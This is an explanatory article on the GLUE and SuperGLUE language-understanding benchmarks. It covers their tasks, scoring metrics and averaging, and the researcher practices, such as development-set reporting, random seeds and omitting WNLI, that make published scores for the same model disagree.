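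Much of CB follows a few regular patterns, so a high score can come largely from examples that fit them. Jiang and de Marneffe wrote five rules based on the training set, such as treating clauses after "I don't think" as contradictions and clauses after words like "might" as entailments. The rules had 81.2% accuracy on the test set, compared with 85.2% for a BERT model fine-tuned on CB. Training on MultiNLI first raised BERT's accuracy to 91.2%. That model had an F1 of 89.4 on the examples the rules got right, but 68.5 on the 47 they got wrong.

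RTE is the same in GLUE and SuperGLUE, so RTE scores from the two benchmarks measure the same thing if both come from the official test set.

### Words and pronouns: WiC and WSC

WiC, or Word-in-Context, tests whether a system can tell different meanings of a word apart. The system is given two short texts that contain the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "board" means meals in "Room and board", but pieces of wood in "He nailed boards across the windows". The texts come from the dictionaries WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary. The word has the same meaning in half of the test pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

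WSC, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In one example, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, and Pete puts them in a book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." The system must determine whether the marked words "Pete" and "He" refer to the same person. The answer is no, because Mark told the lies.

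SuperGLUE replaces the original Winograd Schema Challenge's choice between nouns with a yes/no decision about one noun, to keep systems from relying on strategies that work only in multiple choice. No sentence appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, which removes the overlap that penalised memorisation in WNLI.

The development set is still an imperfect guide to the test set. The training and development examples come from the original Winograd puzzles and a related collection, and changing one word in a development example can change the answer. The test examples come from fiction, as in WNLI, and tend to have more candidate nouns but less ambiguity. The answer is "no" for about 65% of the examples in both the development and test sets, compared with 52% in the training set.

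WNLI and WSC draw on the same puzzles, and their test sets match in size and in the share of negative answers. But they present the puzzles differently, and WNLI has 706 training and development examples while WSC has 658. The same model can therefore get different scores on the two. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) treats them as the same dataset because they share puzzles.

#### How the answer format changes WSC scores

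Developers soon turned WSC back into multiple choice. The first BERT baseline scored about 64%, no better than always answering "no". RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with improved pretraining, scored 89%. Its developers used a separate program to find the other nouns in each sentence, then had the model compare how likely each noun was in the pronoun's place, a method adapted from Kocijan and colleagues' work on WNLI.

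Choosing between the names is easier than judging each one separately. Suppose a model gives "Mark" a probability of 0.4 and "Pete" a probability of 0.2. With a yes/no threshold of 0.5, it rejects both names. If it only has to choose the more likely one, it correctly picks Mark.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, measured the effect of the format by training the same models in six ways. They ran each version 60 times with different settings and random seeds. Moving from the baseline's format to RoBERTa's raised accuracy on the development set by 21.1% for RoBERTa and 10.5% for BERT. The difference was smaller when they combined the five best RoBERTa runs for each format, which scored 80% on the test set with the baseline's format and 86% with RoBERTa's. Part of the benefit therefore came from having fewer failed runs.

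These results suggest that much of the jump from 64% to 89% came from the new format, although RoBERTa also beat BERT when both used the same format. Liu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks either supply the list of nouns or forbid its use.

In some of the original yes/no examples, the words marked as the noun or pronoun don't match the text. The Hugging Face catalog offers a corrected version of the data under the name "wsc.fixed".

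### Errors in the published size table

The dataset sizes in the SuperGLUE paper's table don't match the released files for four tasks. The table has the same numbers in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

| Task | Set | Paper | Released files |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | development | 57 | 56 |
| MultiRC | training | 5,100 | 27,243 |
| MultiRC | development | 953 | 4,848 |
| MultiRC | test | 1,800 | 9,693 |
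| RTE | training | 2,500 | 2,490 |
| RTE | development | 278 | 277 |
| RTE | test | 300 | 3,000 |
| WiC | training | 6,000 | 5,428 |

The RTE test figure is almost certainly missing a zero, since the paper also states that the data is the same as in GLUE. The mistake matters to anyone who uses it to judge whether a difference between two systems is due to chance. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* examples is roughly

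$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a system with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 2.3 points with 300 examples but only 0.7 points with 3,000. A reader who mistakenly used 300 would think a three-point gain might be noise, although the correct figure of 3,000 makes the gain much more convincing.

The MultiRC figures differ because they count different things. The SuperGLUE paper describes its numbers as answers to 456 training, 83 development and 166 test questions. But *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* lists 456 training documents with 5,131 questions, and 83 development documents with 953 questions. *Using Natural Language Relations between Answer Choices for Machine Comprehension* (2020) gives the same numbers of development paragraphs and questions, with 4,848 suggested answers. The SuperGLUE paper must therefore have called the paragraphs "questions" and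 the questions "answers".

The 166 test paragraphs are half of the 332 in the full MultiRC test set. MultiRC's creators planned to release the test data in four stages to keep researchers from gradually fitting their systems to it, and SuperGLUE uses the first two. An early version of the SuperGLUE paper warns that previous MultiRC results, including the estimate of human performance, used only part of SuperGLUE's test data and are not directly comparable with SuperGLUE results.

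WiC's training figure differs too much from the released count for rounding to explain the gap. The released count is safer to use because it is the number of examples people get when they download the data.

### The two diagnostic sets

SuperGLUE has two diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the average. One is GLUE's hand-written set with two labels instead of three. In GLUE, systems relied on MultiNLI, a three-label dataset, for this set. SuperGLUE does not include MultiNLI, so systems use their RTE model instead. Because RTE has only two labels, SuperGLUE merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailment".

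SuperGLUE scores the diagnostic set with the ordinary two-class Matthews correlation instead of R₃. A system no longer loses points for confusing neutral with contradiction, but its RTE model is trained on far fewer examples. SuperGLUE and GLUE diagnostic scores therefore can't be compared, even though the sentences are the same.

The other set, Winogender, tests for gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. It has 356 examples in 178 pairs, and the examples in each pair differ only in the pronoun's gender. In an invented example, the hypothesis "The plumber had fixed the leak" follows from "The plumber told the customer that she had fixed the leak", and still follows if "she" becomes "he". A system that accepts the hypothesis only with "he" may be relying on a stereotype about plumbers.

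Winogender is scored on accuracy and on gender parity, which is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both examples. A system that always answers "not entailment" gets a perfect parity score, even though it ignores the sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore consider a high parity score meaningless unless accuracy is high too.

High accuracy, on the other hand, guarantees fairly high parity. Both examples in a pair have the same correct label, so a system's answers can differ only if exactly one of them is wrong. If the accuracy is *a*, the 178 pairs contain 356(1 − *a*) errors, and each error can make the answers differ in at most one pair. This gives

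$$\text{parity} \geq 1 - \frac{356(1-a)}{178} = 2a - 1$$

A system with 95% accuracy must have a parity score of at least 90%, but at 50% accuracy parity can take any value. Even good results on both metrics do not show that a system is free of gender bias, since it may still be biased on sentences unlike these.

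## How does a set of predictions become one official score?

A team uploads its predictions for the unlabelled test sets, and a script on the GLUE server compares them with the correct labels, computes each task's metrics and averages the results. A submission must cover all nine tasks and the diagnostic set. SuperGLUE works in much the same way.

### Submission and data rules

GLUE and SuperGLUE each allow a user two submissions a day, and SuperGLUE also has a monthly limit of six. Every score reveals something about the hidden labels, a problem that Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe as fundamental to leaderboards.

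Repeated submissions could reveal the test labels of a small task such as WNLI or WSC. Each has 146 test examples, so one answer changes the accuracy by 0.7 points. A team could change a single answer, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. Finding all 146 labels this way would take 73 days at two submissions a day, or about two years at six a month. A cleverer method would need fewer submissions.

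*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) discusses a theoretical result about repeated testing. If developers have already tested *i* models on *N* examples, they can deliberately use the earlier scores to inflate a new one by an amount that grows with √(*i*/*N*). For the same number of submissions, this quantity is about eight times as large for WSC as for ReCoRD, which has 10,000 test examples. The problem may be smaller in practice, since the paper also cites Roelofs and colleagues (2019), who found no significant overfitting of this kind in classification competitions on the website Kaggle.

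SuperGLUE places no restrictions on the type of system, and developers can train a separate model for each task. They can also use any public or private training data, with these exceptions:

- They must use SuperGLUE's own copies of the task data, because some other public copies have different splits. For example, the SuperGLUE team split CB itself, so anyone who trained on the full CommitmentBank would also be training on CB's test examples.
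- They may not use the test inputs in development, even without labels.
- They may not use the annotated dictionary examples that WiC's labels come from, since these would give away the answers.
- Their systems may not share information between test examples. Two WSC examples might ask about the same pronoun but different nouns, and a system that compared them could work out that at most one noun is correct.

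### Accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation

In a task with two answers, one answer counts as positive, such as "paraphrase" in MRPC. Every prediction is then a true positive (*TP*), a false positive (*FP*), a true negative (*TN*) or a false negative (*FN*). A false positive is a pair that the system wrongly calls a paraphrase, and a false negative is a paraphrase that it misses. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct:

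$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + TN + FN}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A system that answers "paraphrase" for every pair in MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, has an accuracy and precision of 68%. Its recall is 100%, because it misses no paraphrases, so its F1 is 2 × 0.68 × 1 / 1.68, or 81%. An F1 of about 80% on MRPC is therefore no evidence of skill. One of the first GLUE baselines, a BiLSTM with attention and ELMo that Wang and colleagues trained separately for each task, scored almost the same as this system, with an accuracy of 68.8% and an F1 of 80.2%.

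F1 ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which answer counts as positive. In QQP, where 37% of the pairs in the full dataset are duplicates, always answering "duplicate" would give an accuracy of 37% and an F1 of 54. Always answering "not duplicate" would give an accuracy of 63% and an F1 of 0. GLUE averages the two metrics, so the less accurate strategy would get the higher task score, 45.5 compared with 31.5.

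The Matthews correlation coefficient, which GLUE uses for CoLA, takes all four counts into account:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(TP+FP)(TN+FN)(TN+FP)}}$$

The Matthews correlation ranges from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right. Always answering "acceptable" on CoLA gives about 70% accuracy but a Matthews correlation of 0, because *TN* and *FN* are both 0 and the formula becomes 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

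A system with some skill can also have a low MCC. Take 1,000 sentences, of which 700 are acceptable. If a system accepts 650 of the 700 acceptable sentences and rejects 100 of the 300 unacceptable ones, its accuracy is 75% and its MCC is

$$\frac{650 \times 100 - 200 \times 50}{\sqrt{700 \times 850 \times 150 \times 300}} \approx 0.336$$

GLUE multiplies this by 100, so the system scores 33.6. The best of the first GLUE baselines happened to get the same score on CoLA. A system can get this score while judging three in four sentences correctly, so it may look worse than it is next to the accuracies in the other columns.

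### Metrics for the other kinds of answer

To average the F1 for CB's three labels, the server treats each label in turn as positive and the other two as negative:

$$F_1^{\text{CB}} = \frac{F_1^{\text{entailment}} + F_1^{\text{neutral}} + F_1^{\text{contradiction}}}{3}$$

The most common label accounts for 121 of the 250 test examples, so a system that always gives it has an accuracy of 48.4%. Its F1 is 65.2 for that label and 0 for each of the other two, which averages to 21.7. The SuperGLUE paper reports this accuracy and average F1 for this system, the majority-class baseline.

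For STS-B, let *x* be the predicted similarities and *y* the human ratings, with means x̄ and ȳ. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The Spearman correlation uses the same formula but first replaces each value with its rank. Suppose people rate five sentence pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a system predicts 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 5. The predictions are in the right order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but they don't form a straight line when plotted against the ratings, so the Pearson correlation is 0.91. If the system swaps its last two predictions, the Spearman correlation falls to 0.90 and the Pearson correlation to 0.66. Pearson falls further because the swapped predictions are far apart in value.

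On MultiRC, a system's F1 over all the suggested answers can be much higher than its exact match. The question about Susan's sick friend has five suggested answers, three of them correct. Suppose a system judges all five correctly. On a second question, with two correct answers out of five, it accepts both but also accepts a wrong one. Across the two questions, it has five true positives, one false positive and no false negatives, so its F1 is 10/11, or 90.9%. Its exact match is 50%, because it judged every answer correctly on one of the two questions.

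Exact match is low for most systems because one wrong answer makes the whole question count as wrong. If a question has five answers, a system that judges 75% of answers correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get all five right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). BERT's exact match on the test set was 24.0%, with an F1 of 70.0.

A constant answer can also score surprisingly well on MultiRC's F1. Rejecting every suggested answer gives an F1 of 0, because there are no true positives. The majority-class baseline has an F1 of 61.1, so it must accept them all. Switching between these two constant answers changes the SuperGLUE average by nearly four points.

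In ReCoRD, F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the correct name is "England" and the system chooses "Bank of England", precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. F1 is therefore 50 out of 100, and exact match is 0.

### From task scores to one average

If a task has two metrics, GLUE and SuperGLUE first average them to get a single task score. They then average the task scores, giving every task the same weight. For *T* tasks, where task *t* has *M*ₜ metrics with values *s*, the official score is

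$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \frac{1}{M_t} \sum_{m=1}^{M_t} s_{t,m} \right)$$

This is called a macro-average. The next table shows the formula applied to the best baseline in the GLUE paper, a BiLSTM with attention and ELMo that Wang and colleagues trained on all the tasks together.

| GLUE task | Published results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.60 |
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.40 |
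| MRPC | 78.0 / 84.4 | 81.20 |
| QQP | 84.3 / 63.1 | 73.70 |
| STS-B | 74.2 / 72.3 | 73.25 |
| MNLI | 74.1 / 74.5 | 74.30 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.80 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.90 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.10 |
| **Total** | | **630.25** |

Dividing 630.25 by nine gives the published score of 70.0. MNLI's matched and mismatched accuracies count as two metrics of one task, even though the leaderboard shows them in separate columns. Averaging all 13 published numbers would give 71.7, because the four tasks with two numbers would count twice.

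SuperGLUE's best initial baseline, BERT with extra training on related datasets, appears in the paper as BERT++.

| SuperGLUE task | Published results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 79.00 |
| CB | 84.7 / 90.4 | 87.55 |
| COPA | 73.8 | 73.80 |
| MultiRC | 70.0 / 24.1 | 47.05 |
| ReCoRD | 72.0 / 71.3 | 71.65 |
| RTE | 79.0 | 79.00 |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.50 |
| WSC | 64.3 | 64.30 |
| **Total** | | **571.85** |

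Dividing 571.85 by eight gives an overall score of 71.5. The majority-class baseline averages 47.1 without any understanding of the text, so the lowest realistic score is well above zero.

Some papers leave out WNLI. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on little text, replaced some of the metrics. The averages in both cases therefore do not follow this formula.

### How much one small task can move the average

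WNLI has only 146 test examples but counts for a ninth of the GLUE score. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the average by 0.08 points, while raising it by the same amount through MNLI takes about 135 more correct answers. By mid-2019 the best systems had reached 90.4% on WNLI, compared with 65.1% for always answering "not entailment". The difference is only 37 answers, but it adds 2.8 points to the average, about a third of the gap between BERT's GLUE score of 80.2 and XLNet's 88.4.

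CB is even more sensitive because of its F1. Its test set has 16 neutral examples. If a system labels all of them as the most common class and gets everything else right, its accuracy is 93.6%, but its F1 for neutral is 0, which lowers its overall F1 to 64.6 and its task score to 79.1. These 16 errors lower the SuperGLUE average by 2.6 points, while the same number of errors on WSC would lower it by 1.4.

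CoLA influences GLUE rankings partly because of the scale of its metric. Random guessing scores about 0 on CoLA and about 50 on QNLI. The GLUE average weights the two tasks equally, so going from guessing to a perfect score adds 11.1 points to the average through CoLA but only 5.6 through QNLI.

This affected the first baselines. Adding ELMo to the BiLSTM with attention and separate training raised its average from 63.9 to 66.5, and CoLA accounted for 2.1 of the 2.6 points. The ELMo version scored slightly higher than GenSen, a pretrained sentence encoder that averaged 66.2. Without CoLA, GenSen would have led 73.5 to 70.5.

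### Are equal weights and arithmetic means a good choice?

Wang and colleagues weighted SuperGLUE's tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for deciding how much each should count. Weighting tasks by their number of test examples can let one task dominate the overall score. In GLUE, QQP would get 92% of the weight because it has 92% of the test examples.

Even with equal weighting, a model's rank depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 models by their average score on every possible combination of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. The order of the top three also varied widely.

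The paper measured the agreement between rankings with the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation between the ranking on a single task and the ranking on all eight was 0.65. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings put about 18% of the pairs of models in a different order. Many of the 55 models were variants of the same basic design, so their scores were probably close and their order easy to change. Some designs never reached the top five in the combinations listed, which suggests that the average score is better for identifying weak models than for choosing between good ones.

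#### Other kinds of mean

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, object to using the arithmetic mean. They prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies *T* scores and takes the *T*-th root, or the harmonic mean, which divides *T* by the sum of 1/score. Both penalise uneven scores. For example, scores of 50 and 100 have an arithmetic mean of 75, a geometric mean of 70.7 and a harmonic mean of 66.7.

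When they recalculated the leaderboards of May 2021, the human estimate rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. They concluded that systems had not yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE. However, their SuperGLUE averages include the two diagnostic sets, which the official score leaves out. Their published numbers make it possible to separate the two changes, here for people and for DeBERTa, the leading system at the time:

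| Results averaged | Type of mean | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight official tasks | arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight official tasks | geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Official tasks and diagnostic sets | arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Official tasks and diagnostic sets | geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 |

DeBERTa leads on the eight official SuperGLUE tasks with either mean, but people lead with either mean when the diagnostic sets are included. The change in ranking therefore comes from adding the diagnostic sets. On the official tasks, the geometric mean widens DeBERTa's lead because people score unusually low on MultiRC (66.9). The diagnostic set probably affects the GLUE ranking too, since Shavrina and Malykh count 11 GLUE tasks.

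The geometric mean is also 0 whenever any task score is 0, and two of the first GLUE baselines scored 0.0 on CoLA. CoLA's metric, the Matthews correlation, can be negative, in which case the geometric mean may not exist.

#### Ranks instead of scores

Another approach ignores the size of the differences between systems. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) ranks the systems on each task, adds up each system's ranks and orders the systems by the total. This avoids the problem with CoLA's scale, because stretching or shrinking a task's scores doesn't change their order.

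They applied the method to 105 systems from the GLUE leaderboard and 24 from SuperGLUE, again including SuperGLUE's diagnostic sets. The new rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.92 and 0.91 with the rankings by mean score. For GLUE, the two methods ordered roughly 4% of the pairs of systems differently. On each benchmark, both methods produced the same top three, but the order changed lower down. On GLUE, the entry DIRL, with an average of 86.7, moved ahead of Zihan, with 87.6. The choice of method therefore matters little when the gap is as large as the one between GPT and BERT, but it can decide which of two close competitors ranks higher.

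Ranks can also make a leaderboard harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to first place. It compares the arithmetic mean with the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a newer set of 24 tasks, the median model needed 13 tasks under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. A plausible reason is that a very large gain on one task counts in full towards an arithmetic mean, but the win rate on that task stops rising once the model beats every competitor.

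The disadvantage of ranks is that the order of two systems can depend on which other systems are included. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on world history, one of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, by their average rank for accuracy, speed and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all the others, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus, although neither model's results had changed. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

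A system's arithmetic mean does not change when other systems join the leaderboard, so researchers can compare BERT's GLUE score of 80.2 directly with an official score from a later year.

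## Why do papers give the same model different GLUE scores?

Many published GLUE scores are unofficial. Researchers often calculate them on the development sets, whose labels are public, and choose which tasks, metrics and training runs to report. They rarely mean to create a new version of GLUE, but their choices can change a model's average by several points and its score on a single task by much more. For example, Devlin and colleagues report a QQP score of 72.1 for the larger version of BERT, while the *RoBERTa* paper (2019) reports 91.3 for the same model. The 72.1 is F1 on the test set, while the 91.3 comes from the development set and appears to be accuracy.

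### Development scores and test scores

Wang and colleagues published both development and test results for GLUE's first baselines, and which model scores higher sometimes depends on which set is used. This table compares separate and joint training for their basic BiLSTM. For tasks with two metrics, it shows the average.

| | Separate, development | Joint, development | Separate, test | Joint, test |
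|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 56.3 | 9.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| QQP | 83.7 | 81.9 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| STS-B | 71.8 | 68.0 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| MRPC | 81.5 | 78.9 | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 66.7 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 64.2 |
| Average without WNLI | 68.0 | 66.2 | 63.9 | 64.1 |

Separate training leads by 6.7 points on the development sets, but joint training leads by 0.3 on the test sets. WNLI accounts for about 5.2 points of this 7-point swing. Models that memorise training examples do badly on WNLI's development set, which probably explains the joint network's 9.9% there. On the WNLI test set, both networks score the same as a model that always gives the same answer.

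QQP lowers both averages on the test sets, where duplicate questions are rarer. Its F1 falls from 82.0 to 61.4 with separate training and from 79.3 to 62.5 with joint training. QQP therefore lowers the nine-task average by 1.3 points for the separate networks and 0.9 for the joint network, which shifts the gap by only 0.4 points in the joint network's favor. STS-B and MRPC shift it by 0.9 and 0.7 points in the same direction, while CoLA and MNLI partly offset these changes. The order still reverses without WNLI, but the joint network then leads by only 0.2 points on the test sets.

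The choice of training runs may also have favoured separate training in the development scores. Wang and colleagues trained each model three times and kept the run with the best development score. They could choose the best run for each of the nine tasks when the networks were separate, but they had to choose one run of a joint network for all nine, so separate training could benefit more from lucky scores on individual tasks.

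The development results also seem to contain a mistake. The pretrained encoder GenSen has development scores of 62.5 on QNLI and 78.4 on RTE, but its test scores are 78.6 and 59.2. The other four pretrained encoders show the same pattern, so the QNLI and RTE development scores for these models are probably swapped. This doesn't affect the averages, but it makes GenSen look better at RTE than BERT.

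### Two releases of QNLI and two ways to solve it

The GLUE team released QNLI twice. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that a flaw in the first release let systems treat the task as an easier one, and that the second release fixed this.

The GLUE paper probably contains results from both releases of QNLI. GenSen scores 82.3 on QNLI and 66.6 overall in the paper's picture of the leaderboard, but 78.6 and 66.2 in the main results table. Its scores on the other eight tasks are identical, so the 3.7-point difference on QNLI, divided by nine, accounts for the whole difference in the average. Another encoder, InferSent, drops from 79.8 to 72.7 on QNLI and from 64.7 to 63.9 overall.

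The re-release is the most likely explanation, but the paper does not say which release the picture shows. All five pretrained encoders have lower QNLI scores in the table than in the picture, but all six sets of separately trained networks have higher ones. The basic BiLSTM rises from 60.8 to 75.7. Harder data alone can't explain these increases, and Wang and colleagues may have changed something else when they retrained these networks.

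Developers later found another way to make QNLI easier. By mid-2019, several leaderboard entries compared a question's candidate answers with one another and labelled only one as correct, instead of judging each pair of question and sentence separately. This helps for the same reason that multiple choice makes WSC easier.

*RoBERTa* says that this method greatly simplifies the task and means the results cannot be compared directly with BERT's. The paper uses ranking for its official submission, as competing submissions did, but ordinary classification for the development results that it compares with BERT's. RoBERTa scored 98.9% on the test set with ranking and 94.7% on the development set with classification. The official submission also combined several models, but no other task score was more than 1.6 points higher on the test set than on the development set, so ranking probably explains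 most of the 4.2-point difference. A difference of that size on one task changes the GLUE average by almost half a point.

### Leaving out WNLI

Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their results table to be fair to GPT, which had scored lower on that task than a system that always gives the same answer. The larger BERT averages 82.1 in that table, compared with its official GLUE score of 80.5.

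They attribute the difference to WNLI, but their average departs from the official one in two other ways. It counts MNLI twice, once for matched and once for mismatched examples, and it uses only one metric each for MRPC, QQP and STS-B. The published numbers make it possible to undo these changes one at a time:

| Calculation | Average |
|---|---|
| As published, without WNLI | 82.1 |
| MNLI counted once | 81.6 |
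| WNLI added, with the constant answer's 65.1 | 79.7 |
| Both metrics used for MRPC, QQP and STS-B (official score) | 80.5 |

The last step raises the average mainly because of QQP, where test accuracy is usually about 20 points higher than F1. These choices also change the gaps between models. BERT leads GPT by 7.0 points in the paper's table and by 7.7 on the leaderboard.

If a model's average over nine tasks is *A* and its WNLI score is *w*, its average without WNLI is

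$$\frac{9A - w}{8} = A + \frac{A - w}{8}$$

Leaving out WNLI therefore helps models that do worse on it than on the other tasks. It raises BERT's official score from 80.5 to 82.4. XLNet scored 90.4% on WNLI, slightly above its average of 88.4, so its score falls to 88.2. The gap between the two models shrinks from 7.9 points to 5.7.

Reporting only one metric can have a similar effect. *RoBERTa* lists a single test score for every task except MNLI. These scores average 89.5 if MNLI counts once, but the official score in the same row, for the same predictions, is 88.5. The official average includes F1 for QQP, while the 90.2 listed for QQP in the table appears to be accuracy.

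### Extra training data

One pretrained model can have several official scores because developers may train it on additional data. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues report scores of 69.0 for BERT and 71.5 for BERT++, which differs only in its extra training for four of the tasks.

| Task | Extra data | BERT | BERT++ | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | MultiNLI | 77.4 | 79.0 | 0.2 |
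| CB | MultiNLI | 79.7 | 87.6 | 1.0 |
| COPA | SWAG | 70.6 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
| RTE | MultiNLI | 71.6 | 79.0 | 0.9 |

The other four scores are the same because Wang and colleagues reused BERT's results. (The paper's text describes an eight-point gain on COPA, but its table lists a gain of 3.2 points.) CB and RTE, both inference tasks like MultiNLI, account for more than three quarters of the improvement.

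A model can get the same kind of help without data from outside GLUE, since MNLI is a GLUE task. For their leaderboard entry, RoBERTa's developers first fine-tuned a model on MNLI, then used it as the starting point for training on RTE, STS-B and MRPC. The RTE score therefore depends on MNLI's training set as well as RTE's own, which is far smaller.

### Random seeds and ensembles

Two fine-tuning runs with the same data, metric and settings can give very different results, because the output layer starts with random values and the training examples are used in a random order. A number called a seed determines each of these.

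Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, they ran every combination of 25 sets of starting values and 25 data orders, or 625 runs per task. They did 225 runs on SST-2. The starting values affect only the small output layer, but they affected scores about as much as the data order did.

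| Development results | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT as reported in *RoBERTa* | 70.4 | 60.6 |
| Best run from Dodge and colleagues | 77.3 | 67.6 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 6.9 | 10.1 |

These two improvements alone would raise a nine-task average by 1.5 points, with no change to the model or the training method. Results on SST-2, which has far more training data, had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. Part of the spread on the small tasks comes from failed runs in which the model almost always gave the most common answer.

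The more runs a researcher does, the higher the best one is likely to be. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *n* runs is

$$\mu + c_n \sigma, \qquad c_5 \approx 1.16, \quad c_{20} \approx 1.87$$

If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best of five runs would be about 2.9 points above the mean, and the best of 20 about 4.7. BERT's scores don't follow a normal distribution because of the failed runs, but its best score was still rising after hundreds of runs. Evaluating the model ten times during each pass through the training data, rather than once at the end of training, raised the best score further.

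On MRPC, BERT's best score from 625 runs was 91.4, while the 90.9 that Dodge and colleagues list for RoBERTa is the median of five runs. BERT's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is the better model. Dodge and colleagues expect that newer models such as RoBERTa would also improve with as many runs.

Tuning other settings separately for each task has a similar effect. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) introduced adapters, small trainable layers inside a model whose original weights mostly stay fixed. With one adapter size for every task, BERT averaged 79.6 on GLUE. Choosing the best of three sizes for each task raised this to 80.0, compared with 80.4 for fine-tuning the whole model. Each result came from whichever of five runs scored best on the validation data.

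Leaderboard entries often combined several runs. RoBERTa's official score comes from ensembles of five to seven models per task, while its development scores are medians for single models. On RTE, RoBERTa scored 88.2% on the test set and 86.6% on the development set. The test result benefited from the ensemble and from earlier training on MNLI, and the two sets contain different examples, so the 1.6-point difference does not measure any one of these effects.

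### Choosing a model on the examples used to report its score

Because the servers limit submissions, many researchers use the development set as a test set. If they also use it to decide when to stop training, the score they report is partly luck, because a model's accuracy goes up and down during training and they choose its highest point.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, measured the effect on RTE. They split the development set in half and always reported accuracy on the second half. In one condition they used the first half to decide when to stop training, and in the other they used the second half for this too. They trained the smaller version of RoBERTa 20 times with each of five methods. The table gives mean accuracy for the runs in which they used accuracy to decide when to stop.

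| Method | What it trains | Stopped on the other half | Stopped on the same half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 79.3 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| Adapters | small added layers | 76.6 | 78.4 | 1.9 |
| Prefix tuning | added vectors at each layer | 57.8 | 67.2 | 9.4 |
| LoRA | small matrices added to existing ones | 75.1 | 77.7 | 2.6 |
| BitFit | only the bias terms | 66.8 | 68.2 | 1.4 |

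Using the same examples twice raised every score, but by very different amounts. Prefix tuning trailed full fine-tuning by 21 points when the halves were separate and by 12 when the same examples were used twice. Researchers therefore cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed number from every method's score, or assume that it cancels out when all the methods in a table share the problem.

Papers can avoid choosing a model and reporting its score on the same development set without using the official server. *3-in-1* (2024), a paper on another method that trains few parameters, criticises earlier work for this and splits the small development sets in half. For their main experiments, Chen and colleagues kept the whole development set for the final score and held back a tenth of the training set to decide when to stop training. *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*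 (2022) did the same.

| Approach | Examples used to choose | Examples used to report | RTE examples in the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official score | development set | test set | 3,000 |
| Common shortcut | development set | same development set | 277 |
| *3-in-1* | half the development set | the other half | 138 |
| Chen and colleagues' main experiments | a tenth of the training set | development set | 277 |

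The last two approaches remove the bias but have drawbacks. With 138 examples, one answer changes RTE accuracy by 0.7 points. Holding back a tenth of RTE's training set leaves about 2,240 examples, which could lower a model's score because the training set is already small.

### What the footnotes to LoRA's table show

Many later papers follow the format of the GLUE table in *LoRA* (2021), which introduced low-rank adaptation. LoRA keeps a model's pretrained weights fixed and trains two small matrices alongside some of the existing ones, so adapting the smaller RoBERTa means training 0.3 million parameters instead of 125 million. The paper's table leaves out WNLI and reports one metric for each of the other eight tasks: Matthews correlation for CoLA, Pearson correlation for STS-B and accuracy for the rest.

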